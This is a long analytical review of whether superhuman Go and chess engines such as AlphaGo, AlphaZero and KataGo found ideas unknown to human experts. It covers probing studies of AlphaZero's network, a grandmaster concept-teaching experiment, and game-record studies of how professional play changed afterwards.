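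Silver told The Economist that AlphaGo Zero seemed to play in a distinctly non-human style. Professionals had a similar impression of AlphaGo's games against itself. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan warns readers that White's twentieth move in one of these games is not a misprint. He consulted Gu Li and Zhou about an earlier exchange in the same game, and they judged it unusual but harmless. Much of what looks new in Go may likewise be unfamiliar without being any better than the familiar moves.

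### AlphaZero's chess

In chess, AlphaZero mostly confirmed the openings that people already used. The first AlphaZero paper (2017) examined the twelve most popular human openings and reported that the program had discovered all of them and played them frequently during training. It later largely gave up some of them, including the French Defence, which it had used a good deal early in training. But the openings it ended up favouring were also part of human theory. Against the king's pawn it favoured the Berlin Defence, which Vladimir Kramnik used to take the world title from Kasparov in 2000. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, replaced some human joseki with sequences that nobody had played.

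*Game Changer* (2019) is the fullest account of AlphaZero's style. It is by Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, who had access to a large collection of AlphaZero's games. One chapter covers how AlphaZero advanced the rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board, towards the enemy king and often left it two squares from the far edge. There the pawn takes squares away from the king, and it can remain a danger into the endgame.

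Long before AlphaZero, grandmasters attacked with the rook's pawn to open a line against the king, especially when the kings were on opposite sides of the board. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was also known for pushing his rook's pawns in quiet positions. AlphaZero attacked with the rook's pawn more often and in a wider range of positions. It also used the advanced pawn to restrict the king for a long time, whereas players had mostly thought of it as a way to open a line.

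Sadler and Regan also describe how AlphaZero gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, to make its own pieces more mobile and its opponent's less so. It could wait dozens of moves for a return. Human players had done this too. Tigran Petrosian gave up a rook for a bishop against Samuel Reshevsky in 1953 to stop his opponent's central pawns, with no immediate way of winning anything back. Mikhail Tal was known for sacrifices that nobody could fully calculate. In one of its best-known wins against Stockfish, AlphaZero used a pawn sacrifice that grandmasters already called the Polugaevsky Gambit, after Lev Polugaevsky, who had played it in 1980.

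AlphaZero astonished people partly because it did not play like earlier engines, which had a reputation for grabbing material and defending it accurately. Kasparov, writing in *Science* in 2018, was pleased to find that its dynamic style resembled his own. Carlsen named AlphaZero among his influences in 2019. Neither treated its play as something that humans could not follow. The new part was how often such sacrifices work, and against how strong a defence. (Later experiments looked inside AlphaZero's network for concepts that grandmasters lacked, which its published games alone can't settle.)

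### Is the Go list longer or deeper?

| Idea | What experts already had | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Go: move 37 | Shoulder hits on lower lines | Using one on the fifth line in that position |
| Go: early 3-3 invasion | The invasion and its textbook continuation | Playing it early and leaving the corner unsettled |
| Go: Magic Sword | The joseki family | Accepting confinement in return for territory |
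| Go: AlphaGo Zero's joseki | Many of the same starting moves | Several continuations |
| Chess: openings | All of the most popular ones | Which ones to prefer |
| Chess: rook's pawn | Attacks with the same pawn | Using it routinely as a lasting restriction |
| Chess: long-term sacrifices | Examples from Petrosian, Tal and others | How often and in what positions they work |

The Go ideas in this table contradict standard teaching more directly than the chess ideas do. A good Go teacher in 2015 would have told a pupil not to play the early 3-3 invasion, while a good chess teacher would have warned against careless pawn moves and sacrifices but also shown the pupil Petrosian's and Tal's games.

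But these lists are not random samples of moves. Commentators remember move 37 because it shocked them, and few people discuss the hundreds of moves in the same match that any professional might have chosen. Surprise can also make a move seem more profound than it is. One commenter in the LessWrong thread compares move 37 to a move in the Deep Blue match that unsettled Kasparov, though the program had reportedly picked it at random.

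Explanations written afterwards have their own bias, because commentators who know that a move is good can nearly always find a reason for it. DeepMind commissioned or published much of the early commentary on AlphaGo. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), the commentaries by Fan, Gu and Zhou included AlphaGo's assessments during the games. A fairer test would show professionals unfamiliar positions, some with the engine's move and some with a plausible inferior one, and ask which is which. If they could explain both equally well, their explanations would be worth little.

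New ideas are also hard to count in the same way for both games. Chess players call a move a novelty if it does not appear in earlier recorded games, and they memorise long sequences to prepare one. Go openings branch too widely for this. KataGo's developer notes that Go players usually can't prepare exact lines for a particular opponent as chess players do. A Go game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen, so a move attracts attention only if it breaks a general rule. In chess, AlphaZero produced plenty of moves that were missing from earlier games but few that broke a general rule.

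The lists are also hard to compare because chess players had strong engines long before Go players did. The early 3-3 invasion might have shocked Go players much less if they had spent the 1990s analysing it with a program only as strong as they were.

Even with these allowances, Go players probably held more mistaken beliefs about openings than chess players did. Within months, Go professionals changed corner sequences that they had taught for generations. It is less clear that the mistakes hurt their results much. KataGo's developer says that in many of AlphaGo Master's sixty wins, the human was already far behind by the end of the opening, by strong programs' evaluations, and he expects that today's professionals would do better. But he doesn't think better openings matter much in games between people, because their later errors are so much larger than a small opening advantage. He suspects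 that players have gained more from using programs to find and correct their ordinary mistakes, as chess players have long done.

The new Go ideas also don't seem harder to understand than the chess ones. Players could quickly grasp the reasons for the 3-3 invasion and the Magic Sword line, so in those cases the old theory was wrong in a fairly regular way. The judgement behind move 37 is harder to teach, and KataGo's developer says that programs constantly suggest such situational moves, each only slightly better than what a professional might play. Those moves fit the idea of an irregular game, with a long list of exceptions and no short rule. But the play that is hardest to understand in either game is still found in the chess endgame tables, in positions with six or seven pieces.

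## Inside AlphaZero: what it knows and what grandmasters could learn

Commentators describe AlphaZero's moves using concepts they already have. If AlphaZero uses concepts that humans lack, commentators might describe them in familiar terms and miss what is new. A chess blogger explains in Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that engines that learn from scratch don't inherit human biases, so they might represent chess very differently. Researchers can look for such differences in the network itself.

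### Reading human concepts off a network

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a long list of numbers and transforms it, through a series of steps called layers, into move probabilities and an estimate of who is winning. The numbers at each layer are called activations. Each of the twenty main layers has 16,384 activations, and programmers did not assign a meaning to any of them.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used a method called probing to search these activations for human concepts. It began with concepts that a program can calculate for any position. For example, "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and "mobility" scores how freely a side's pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function, and the researchers programmed another 116.

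For each concept and each layer, they fitted a simple formula, the probe, to the activations z:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b.

They chose the weights w and the constant b to bring g as close as possible to the concept's true value, usually on 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on the weights kept most of them at zero. (For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability.) They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions and scored it by

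r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the concept's average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The probe has to be simple because a more powerful model could work out the concept from the arrangement of the pieces, and its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. The researchers also ran probes on the raw input and on an untrained network with random weights. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training must have made the concept easier to extract.

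The probes recovered many concepts. The longer 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports an r² above 0.75 for predicting Stockfish 8's overall score from tenth-layer activations after at least 64,000 training steps. Other probes detected whether a player was in check, could capture the enemy queen or faced checkmate on the next move. Detecting that last threat requires the network to look one move ahead without any search.

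AlphaZero acquired these concepts in a recognisable order. Training lasted a million steps, and for many concepts the probes did badly until about step 32,000, then improved rapidly. The researchers also tried to use a handful of human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. Material and space (control of territory) had some weight after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility had little until about 32,000. When they used only the difference between the two sides in the number of each piece, the implied piece values settled near the textbook ones after 128,000 steps.

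Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar view by studying games between successive versions before he saw the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material in complicated positions and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. Later versions mostly improved at judging which attacks on the king would work. Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before learning when to sacrifice them.

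So a program that never saw a human game learned many of the concepts humans use in chess. The results for specific concepts are better evidence of this than the high r² for Stockfish's overall score, because two good evaluations of the same positions will largely agree about who is winning, however they reach that conclusion. But all the test positions came from human games, where human concepts presumably work best. AlphaZero could depend more on other concepts in positions from its own games.

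### What the probes left unexplained

The probes barely detected some concepts, especially ones about pawns. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, or the method may have missed them. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe for a pawn concept may need many activations, which the penalty discourages.

Probes predict Stockfish's scores for material and threats best from the early layers of a well-trained network, and much less well from later ones. For material, this drop appears only after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may calculate something like Stockfish's score and then replace it with a different assessment, which would fit its willingness to sacrifice pieces. Or it may keep the score in a form that a simple formula can't extract.

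For most concepts, accuracy stopped improving around the tenth of the twenty layers. The later layers may be selecting moves or calculating features that nobody had thought to test for. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The later layers could therefore contain many ideas that people lack, but these findings don't show that they contain any.

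Some disagreements between AlphaZero and Stockfish reflect how each program divides the work between search and evaluation, rather than a new chess idea. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's overall score were furthest off. In all twelve where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows exchanges further, so its evaluation formula needn't account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

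Probing also shows only correlation. A probe for king safety may succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies a safe king. Even if the network does represent king safety, the probe can't show that the network uses that representation to choose moves.

### Different routes through the openings

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed as it trained, while the range humans play widened over time. Before training, the network gave all twenty legal first moves about the same probability. After a million training steps, its choice was about as varied as a random pick among seven moves. Nearly all recorded human games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn advancing two squares, but by the end of the twentieth century top players' choices were about as varied as a random pick among four moves. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the two histories differ. One possible reason is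 that the human records come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner.

They also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared how the networks answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings. In this opening, White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's king's pawn. Black's main replies are to develop the other knight (the Berlin Defence) or to attack the bishop with the rook's pawn. Two of the networks gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%.

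Many players today consider the two replies equally good, and the split between training runs supports that view. The split also makes AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin Defence weaker evidence that the Berlin is better, since another run might have settled on the pawn move just as firmly. So even when a superhuman program strongly prefers a move, the human alternative may be no worse.

### Turning a line of play into a concept

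Probing can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

To decide where in the network to look, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through it. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. For example, two activations that always rise and fall in step count as one direction.

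| | AlphaZero's games | Grandmasters' games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 88 | 86 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,771 | 6,544 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions and the human games span 7,857, so at least 412 directions are found only in AlphaZero's games. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the human ones, so the difference arises inside the network. The difference of about 5% suggests that layer 19 is a good place to search for ideas people have missed, but it doesn't measure the share of chess knowledge they are missing, because a direction need not correspond to an idea.

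Schut and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind AlphaZero's plans. They went through AlphaZero's games for positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Whatever separates the two versions must be something that AlphaZero learned late in training. (The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the stronger version an expected score of 0.68. The standard formula gives 0.61 for 75 points, and a score of 0.68 would require a gap of about 130.)

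When AlphaZero searches such a position, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that the chosen line contains more of some useful concept. They represented the concept by a list of weights v, with one weight per activation, so that v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z. They then solved this problem:

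minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ are those after t moves of a rejected line. Minimising the sum makes most of the weights zero, so the concept depends on few activations. (If every weight were zero, v would satisfy these conditions trivially, so the problem makes sense only if the chosen line has to win by some margin.)

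Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the chosen line leads to (2, 1, 5) and the rejected line to (2, 4, 3). The weights (0, 0, 1) separate them, because 5 is more than 3, but so do the weights (0, −1, 0), because −1 is more than −4. If the chosen line leads to (1, 3, 4) at the next step and the rejected line to (3, 2, 1), then of these two, only (0, 0, 1) still separates them. Schut and colleagues narrowed the possible weights in the same way, by comparing the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off at several different points.

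For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might have been arbitrary.

### Keeping only teachable and novel concepts

This procedure produces many candidates, but some are familiar concepts and others describe only a single position. Schut and colleagues removed these with two filters, one for teachability and one for novelty. These filters closely match the two requirements for open-endedness.

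To test whether a concept could be taught, they first collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same weights favour AlphaZero's chosen line over a rejected one. Their student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

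The students that trained on prototypes did better on new examples of the same concept than those that trained on random positions. They reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. But they also did better when tested on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from studying instructive positions in general, whatever concept they illustrated.

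To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights v by combining the k most important directions from the human games, then did the same with those from AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates survived both filters.

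A concept can pass this test without being new to grandmasters. The filter compares positions that came up in games, so it may pass an idea that players understand but rarely get the chance to use. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to older ones, such as a long-term sacrifice, and may be new only in the positions where it applies. They chose a numerical measure partly because any description in words would make a concept sound familiar.

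### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each three or four concepts. In the first phase, the grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random. They never described the concepts in words or told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

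| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 47% |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% to 47% |

(For the fourth grandmaster, Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points. That would be right for 7 out of 16, or 44%, but 7 out of 15 makes it 9 points.)

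All four grandmasters improved, but by only eleven puzzles in total. One gained five, and the others gained three, two and one. If a player has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle and learns nothing, their scores on two sets of twelve will typically differ by about two puzzles just by luck.

Across the thirteen concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. Given these counts, the standard error can't be that small. Even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as possible over the ten concepts that changed, it would be about 0.32, putting the gain less than three standard errors above zero. A gain that large would still be unlikely to come from luck alone, but the evidence is much weaker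 than the published figures suggest.

### One puzzle: a bishop takes a detour

In one of the puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero played the bishop further forward, to g5. In the line it calculated, Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

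Black castles, putting the king behind that pawn. After some captures in the centre, White's queen stands on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for a bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points, and goes on developing the other pieces.

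White stands better because Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves the king exposed. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost, so the queen sacrifice depends on a bishop move that seems to achieve almost nothing.

Strong players know how to provoke a weakening pawn move, and they know that a queen sacrifice can work. AlphaZero prepared a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage by provoking such a pawn move several moves earlier. Like most of its other chess novelties, this used known ideas in an unexpected place.

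Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White begins with a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster could explain several purposes of the queen move after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, but called the pawn break "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four afterwards.

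Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind both puzzles as using tactical threats for strategic and defensive ends, often by improving the position of the pieces. They admit that this description may not fully capture the concept, and that what the two puzzles share may not be obvious. They also found that the concept is related to the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing material, but a player could hardly find the queen sacrifice from those labels. The grandmasters could follow each plan once they saw it, but nobody has put into words the general idea that is supposed to connect the two.

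### Is AlphaZero's knowledge within human reach?

Schut and colleagues concluded in their 2023 preprint that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". They later wrote on their Oxford research group's website that the concepts are "at the frontier of human understanding", and called the human study preliminary. The more cautious wording is better because the researchers chose the concepts for being teachable.

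The teachability filter would have removed any idea that even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, so no grandmaster would have seen it. The search also covered only concepts that depend on a few activations in a simple additive way, and it looked for a single concept behind each plan. The grandmasters' results therefore don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The share of candidates discarded, 97.6%, doesn't measure how much is opaque either, because many of them were probably familiar concepts or patterns that applied to only one position.

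The experiment also lacked a control group. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned what kind of answer to expect. The puzzles came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and many of the answers go against ordinary principles. A player who got all twelve wrong and then saw the solutions might start to distrust the first natural move without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues consider this possibility but think it affects grandmasters less, since they routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious.

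Between the two tests, a second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers ran that comparison with their student networks and found that part of the benefit carried over to unrelated positions. It would have been harder to arrange with world champions because there are very few of them.

Moreover, an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who found an equally good move got no credit, and one who learned AlphaZero's preferences could score higher without playing any better. The training runs that differed over the Ruy Lopez show that such preferences can be strong but arbitrary. Leaving out lines that AlphaZero rated about equally only reduces this problem, because the ratings also come from AlphaZero. Using a different engine to check the answers marked wrong would show how many were real mistakes.

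Even after studying, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of the 51 new puzzles. One of them said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. But they had limited time and only four examples of each concept, while chess players usually learn a new pattern from many more. These results suggest that a few world champions could quickly learn to recognise some of AlphaZero's unusual plans. Expert study of the long endgame wins produced much less.

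### The same questions about Go networks

Stockfish's handwritten evaluation has formulas for chess concepts such as king safety, but Go has no equivalent. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein instead used about 10,000 games with written human comments. They trained simple probes to predict from a network's activations whether a comment on the position would mention a particular Go term, such as *atari* (a group is one move from capture).

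The probes worked on two Go networks, one trained to imitate human players and the other trained by reinforcement learning from the results of games, so chess networks aren't the only game-playing networks that contain human concepts. In both Go networks, the later layers gave the best predictions, whereas in AlphaZero's chess network accuracy for most concepts levelled off halfway through and sometimes fell. This difference doesn't establish that Go networks think more like people, because the Go probes relied on comments, which reflect what a human found worth mentioning, while the chess concepts were formulas that apply to every position.

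Tomlin and colleagues looked for terms that Go players already use, and Schut and colleagues tested only chess. Neither group measured how much a Go network has learned that professionals don't know, or how well professionals could learn it. The grandmaster study therefore doesn't show whether people have more to learn from engines in Go than in chess, or whether what engines have learned is harder to understand in Go.

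To find out, researchers would have to take Go professionals through the same three phases, preferably with a control group in both games. They couldn't rely on comparing the ranks alone, because a rank depends on the size of the network and the number of positions. They would also have to choose the human games for the novelty filter carefully. Go professionals have taken up the early 3-3 invasion since AlphaGo, so a filter based on recent games might reject it as human knowledge, while one based on games from 2015 would be more likely to accept it as new.

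## Human play before and after superhuman engines

If engines found ideas that people had missed, professionals should have started to play differently once they could study those engines. Game records let us check this. Professionals can't consult a program during a match, so any change reflects what they learned beforehand.

### Professional Go since 1950

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to score 5.86 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of their games. In every position, KataGo picked its own move. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional chose. With win rates in per cent, the decision quality index is

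DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move).

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move 49%, the professional scores 97.

Between 1950 and 2016 the index hardly changed, although Shin and colleagues had expected players to improve gradually. Then it jumped. According to ZME Science, the yearly medians stayed between roughly −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016 and were above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. (These are changes from a baseline, since raw scores are close to 100.)

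Human play may have improved slowly even during the flat stretch. Shin and colleagues controlled for differences between players, so their yearly figures mainly reflect how individual players changed over their careers. If each generation started out a little better than the last and then stayed at that level, the figures would barely rise, even though the average game would improve.

The novelty index is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes a game's sequence different from every earlier game in the archive, so a game that leaves known sequences at move 10 scores 50. The index should fall as the archive grows, and it did until superhuman programs arrived, when it rose sharply. ZME Science reports that 63% of games showed novel strategies in 2015 and 88% in 2018. Those percentages presumably count only early departures, because 99% of openings in the data are new by move 21. The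 index also doesn't distinguish a new idea from familiar moves played in an unfamiliar order.

Shin and colleagues then estimated how quality depended on novelty before and after the programs arrived, controlling for the player and the move number. The table shows what their coefficients imply, in percentage points. "Novel" means the first new move of a game.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
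|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points, almost twice as much as other moves. Before the programs arrived, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was still worse, but by only 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, which may have improved their decisions. But by these coefficients, novel moves can directly account for only about 3% of the total gain, because each game has just one among up to sixty moves. Exploring may have helped indirectly, if players who experimented in some games learned to judge positions better in all of them.

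### Memorised moves

Memorising the programs' moves without understanding them does not seem to explain all of the improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although nearly every game has reached a new position by then. So did moves made immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

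They also checked whether professionals had copied their novel openings from AI. They generated 600,000 moves of a superhuman program playing itself and added them to the archive as if they dated from just before AlphaGo's victory, so that any opening found in these games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 games at sixty moves each, and professionals could have seen many other lines while studying with their own programs.

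These tests make it unlikely that players just memorised whole-board sequences. But Go players mostly memorise corner sequences, called joseki. A professional can play a long joseki from memory on a board that nobody has seen before, because the other three corners differ. Joseki study also covers how to punish common mistakes, so a player may have a memorised answer ready when the opponent departs from the best line. Players who memorised their answers would still have learned something they had missed. But if much of the improvement came from memorised corners, it is little evidence of how well players understand the engines' ideas.

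### Four centuries of openings

Over a longer period, the break looks much smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) classifies 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves. These moves can be played in 16,902 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Players in the archive used only 256 of them, and eight account for 90% of the games.

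Beheim measured diversity as an effective number of openings,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games with opening i. Two equally popular openings count as 2, but if one of them has 90% of the games, they count as only about 1.4. Over the whole archive, D is 11.1. It reached 25.7 at its peak, before the end of the Second World War, and fell to low points in 1996 and 2012. When superhuman programs arrived, it recovered moderately.

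Beheim also measured how much each year's mix of openings differed from the previous year's. This difference spiked in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and the third to fifth moves show a similar pattern. He also mapped games by how similar their first fifty moves were. Some existing clusters grew slightly after AlphaGo, but no new ones formed. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of how people and AI create things together, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) call the disruption "modest and short-lived". They base this on Beheim's analysis, so the review isn't separate evidence.

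The Beheim and Shin studies drew on the same archive, and their findings are compatible. Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is how much a single work differs from earlier ones, from diversity, which is how much the works in a collection differ from one another. If all professionals switched to the same new joseki, novelty would rise at first while diversity fell.

The two analyses also cover different parts of the game. The first two moves usually claim two corners, while joseki are the standard sequences played in a corner afterwards. An early 3-3 invasion, for example, can only come after the opponent has claimed a corner. Players could therefore make the same first two moves as in 2015 and still play the rest of the opening quite differently.

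Beheim's yearly comparison measures change from one year to the next, so the "short-lived" rise shows only that players stopped switching, and they may have kept their new openings. Suppose everyone used opening A in 2017 and opening B in 2018 and 2019. The measure would be at its maximum for 2018 and zero for 2019, although nobody had gone back to A. The quality scores, which were still high in 2021, suggest that players kept what they had learned.

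The absence of new opening families is better evidence that the change was modest. Beheim adds that programs that learned without human games arrived at many of the same openings as people. He thinks professionals in 2016 need not have found AlphaGo's play revolutionary, though players a century earlier would have. Professionals seem to have had the broad plans right and many details wrong. This is closer to Sanders's account of chess than the excitement over AlphaGo suggested.

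### How entangled the board becomes

Go players can settle one fight before starting the next, or leave several unsettled so that each move may affect all of them. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) describes positions with several unsettled fights as having high "strategic tension" and measures this tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026.

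For each position, KataGo estimates who will end up controlling each point. The researchers add a stone at random and record how the estimates change around each group of stones and in each contested area. They repeat this with other random stones. If the prospects of two groups keep changing together, in the same or opposite directions, the groups depend on each other. The strength of the link between groups or areas i and j is

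w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19.

Here d is the distance between them, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, and Δ is the change in expected control after a random stone. The factors E depend on how many free points a group touches or how large an area is, and 19 is the width of the board.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these links. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w. Adding a second, separate pair with the same link strength leaves the tension at w, but three groups that all depend on one another at that strength have a tension of 2w. The measure therefore rises when fights become connected, but not when more isolated fights are added.

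Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 games for each four-year period. The total was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its pre-2008 level. They attribute the rise to players learning from AI. General improvement in play is an unlikely explanation, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger.

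But AlphaGo can't have started a rise that began about eight years before it beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early search programs such as Crazy Stone had recently appeared, but professionals were still much stronger and had little reason to imitate them. One possible cause is online play. Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since players began to meet on the internet. AlphaGo may then have accelerated the rise.

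Beginners and programs that move at random produce more tension than professionals do, so high tension isn't good in itself. Tension also makes the game harder for people. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the error rates of the engines in the study seem to stay low. Professionals may have adopted a style of play that they can't yet handle as well as the engines can.

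### Who learned the most

Leela (not Leela Chess Zero), the first publicly available Go program much stronger than the best professionals, came out in 2017. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) compared 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals played before and after its release, between 2015 and 2019. Before the release, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning probability compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the loss was about 0.76 points (30.5%) smaller.

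Players at every level improved, but less skilled professionals gained more than the best ones, and younger players gained more than older ones. Choi and colleagues think younger players were more open to the programs and better able to use them. Players improved mostly by making fewer moves that lost ten or more points and by making their worst mistake in each game less severe.

This fits the view of KataGo's main developer, who suspects that players have benefited more from correcting ordinary mistakes than from new openings. However, the improvement was largest early in the game, where better openings would also improve play.

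### An engine as the judge

These studies use engines to judge people who have learned from engines. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and measures how close each move comes to the level of AI programs. A player who picks up an engine's habits will therefore score higher, whether or not those habits are good.

Suppose two joseki are equally good, but KataGo wrongly rates one a percentage point higher. Professionals used to split evenly between them, and now they all play the one KataGo rates higher. The average score for that choice rises by half a point, though nobody plays any better. Shin and colleagues found an overall rise of only about 0.6 points per move, so shifts like this could account for some of it.

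Imitation probably doesn't account for all of the rise in engine scores. A move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by ten percentage points is seldom just a matter of taste, and Choi and colleagues found fewer of those moves. They also found that better-scoring moves helped players win games against other humans. The engine's scores therefore reflect more than taste, but we can't tell how much of the rise is real improvement and how much is imitation.

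Using a second engine as the judge would help only a little, because the strongest Go programs learned in similar ways and may rate moves similarly. A better test would have been to have professionals play the same program at the same handicap every few years and count their wins, although they might have learned to exploit that program's weaknesses.

### Chess and average centipawn loss

Chess analysts usually measure accuracy by average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If an engine puts a player half a pawn ahead after the best move and a fifth of a pawn ahead after the move played, that move loses 30 centipawns. Over n moves,

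average centipawn loss = (1/n) × Σ (evaluation after the best move − evaluation after the move played).

A lower figure means closer agreement with the engine, so it has the same circularity as the Go indices. The figure also depends on the kind of positions a player reaches. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to compare world champions by their average loss. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, scored better than Kasparov and Kramnik. He preferred simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid.

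Average losses in world championship games have broadly fallen since the nineteenth century, and some of the fall came long before players had engines. A 2024 study by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, cited by Beheim, found that human skill rose noticeably after Deep Blue, especially among young players in the early 2000s, and that players have improved steadily since. Neither Stockfish nor AlphaZero produced a clear break like the one in Go.

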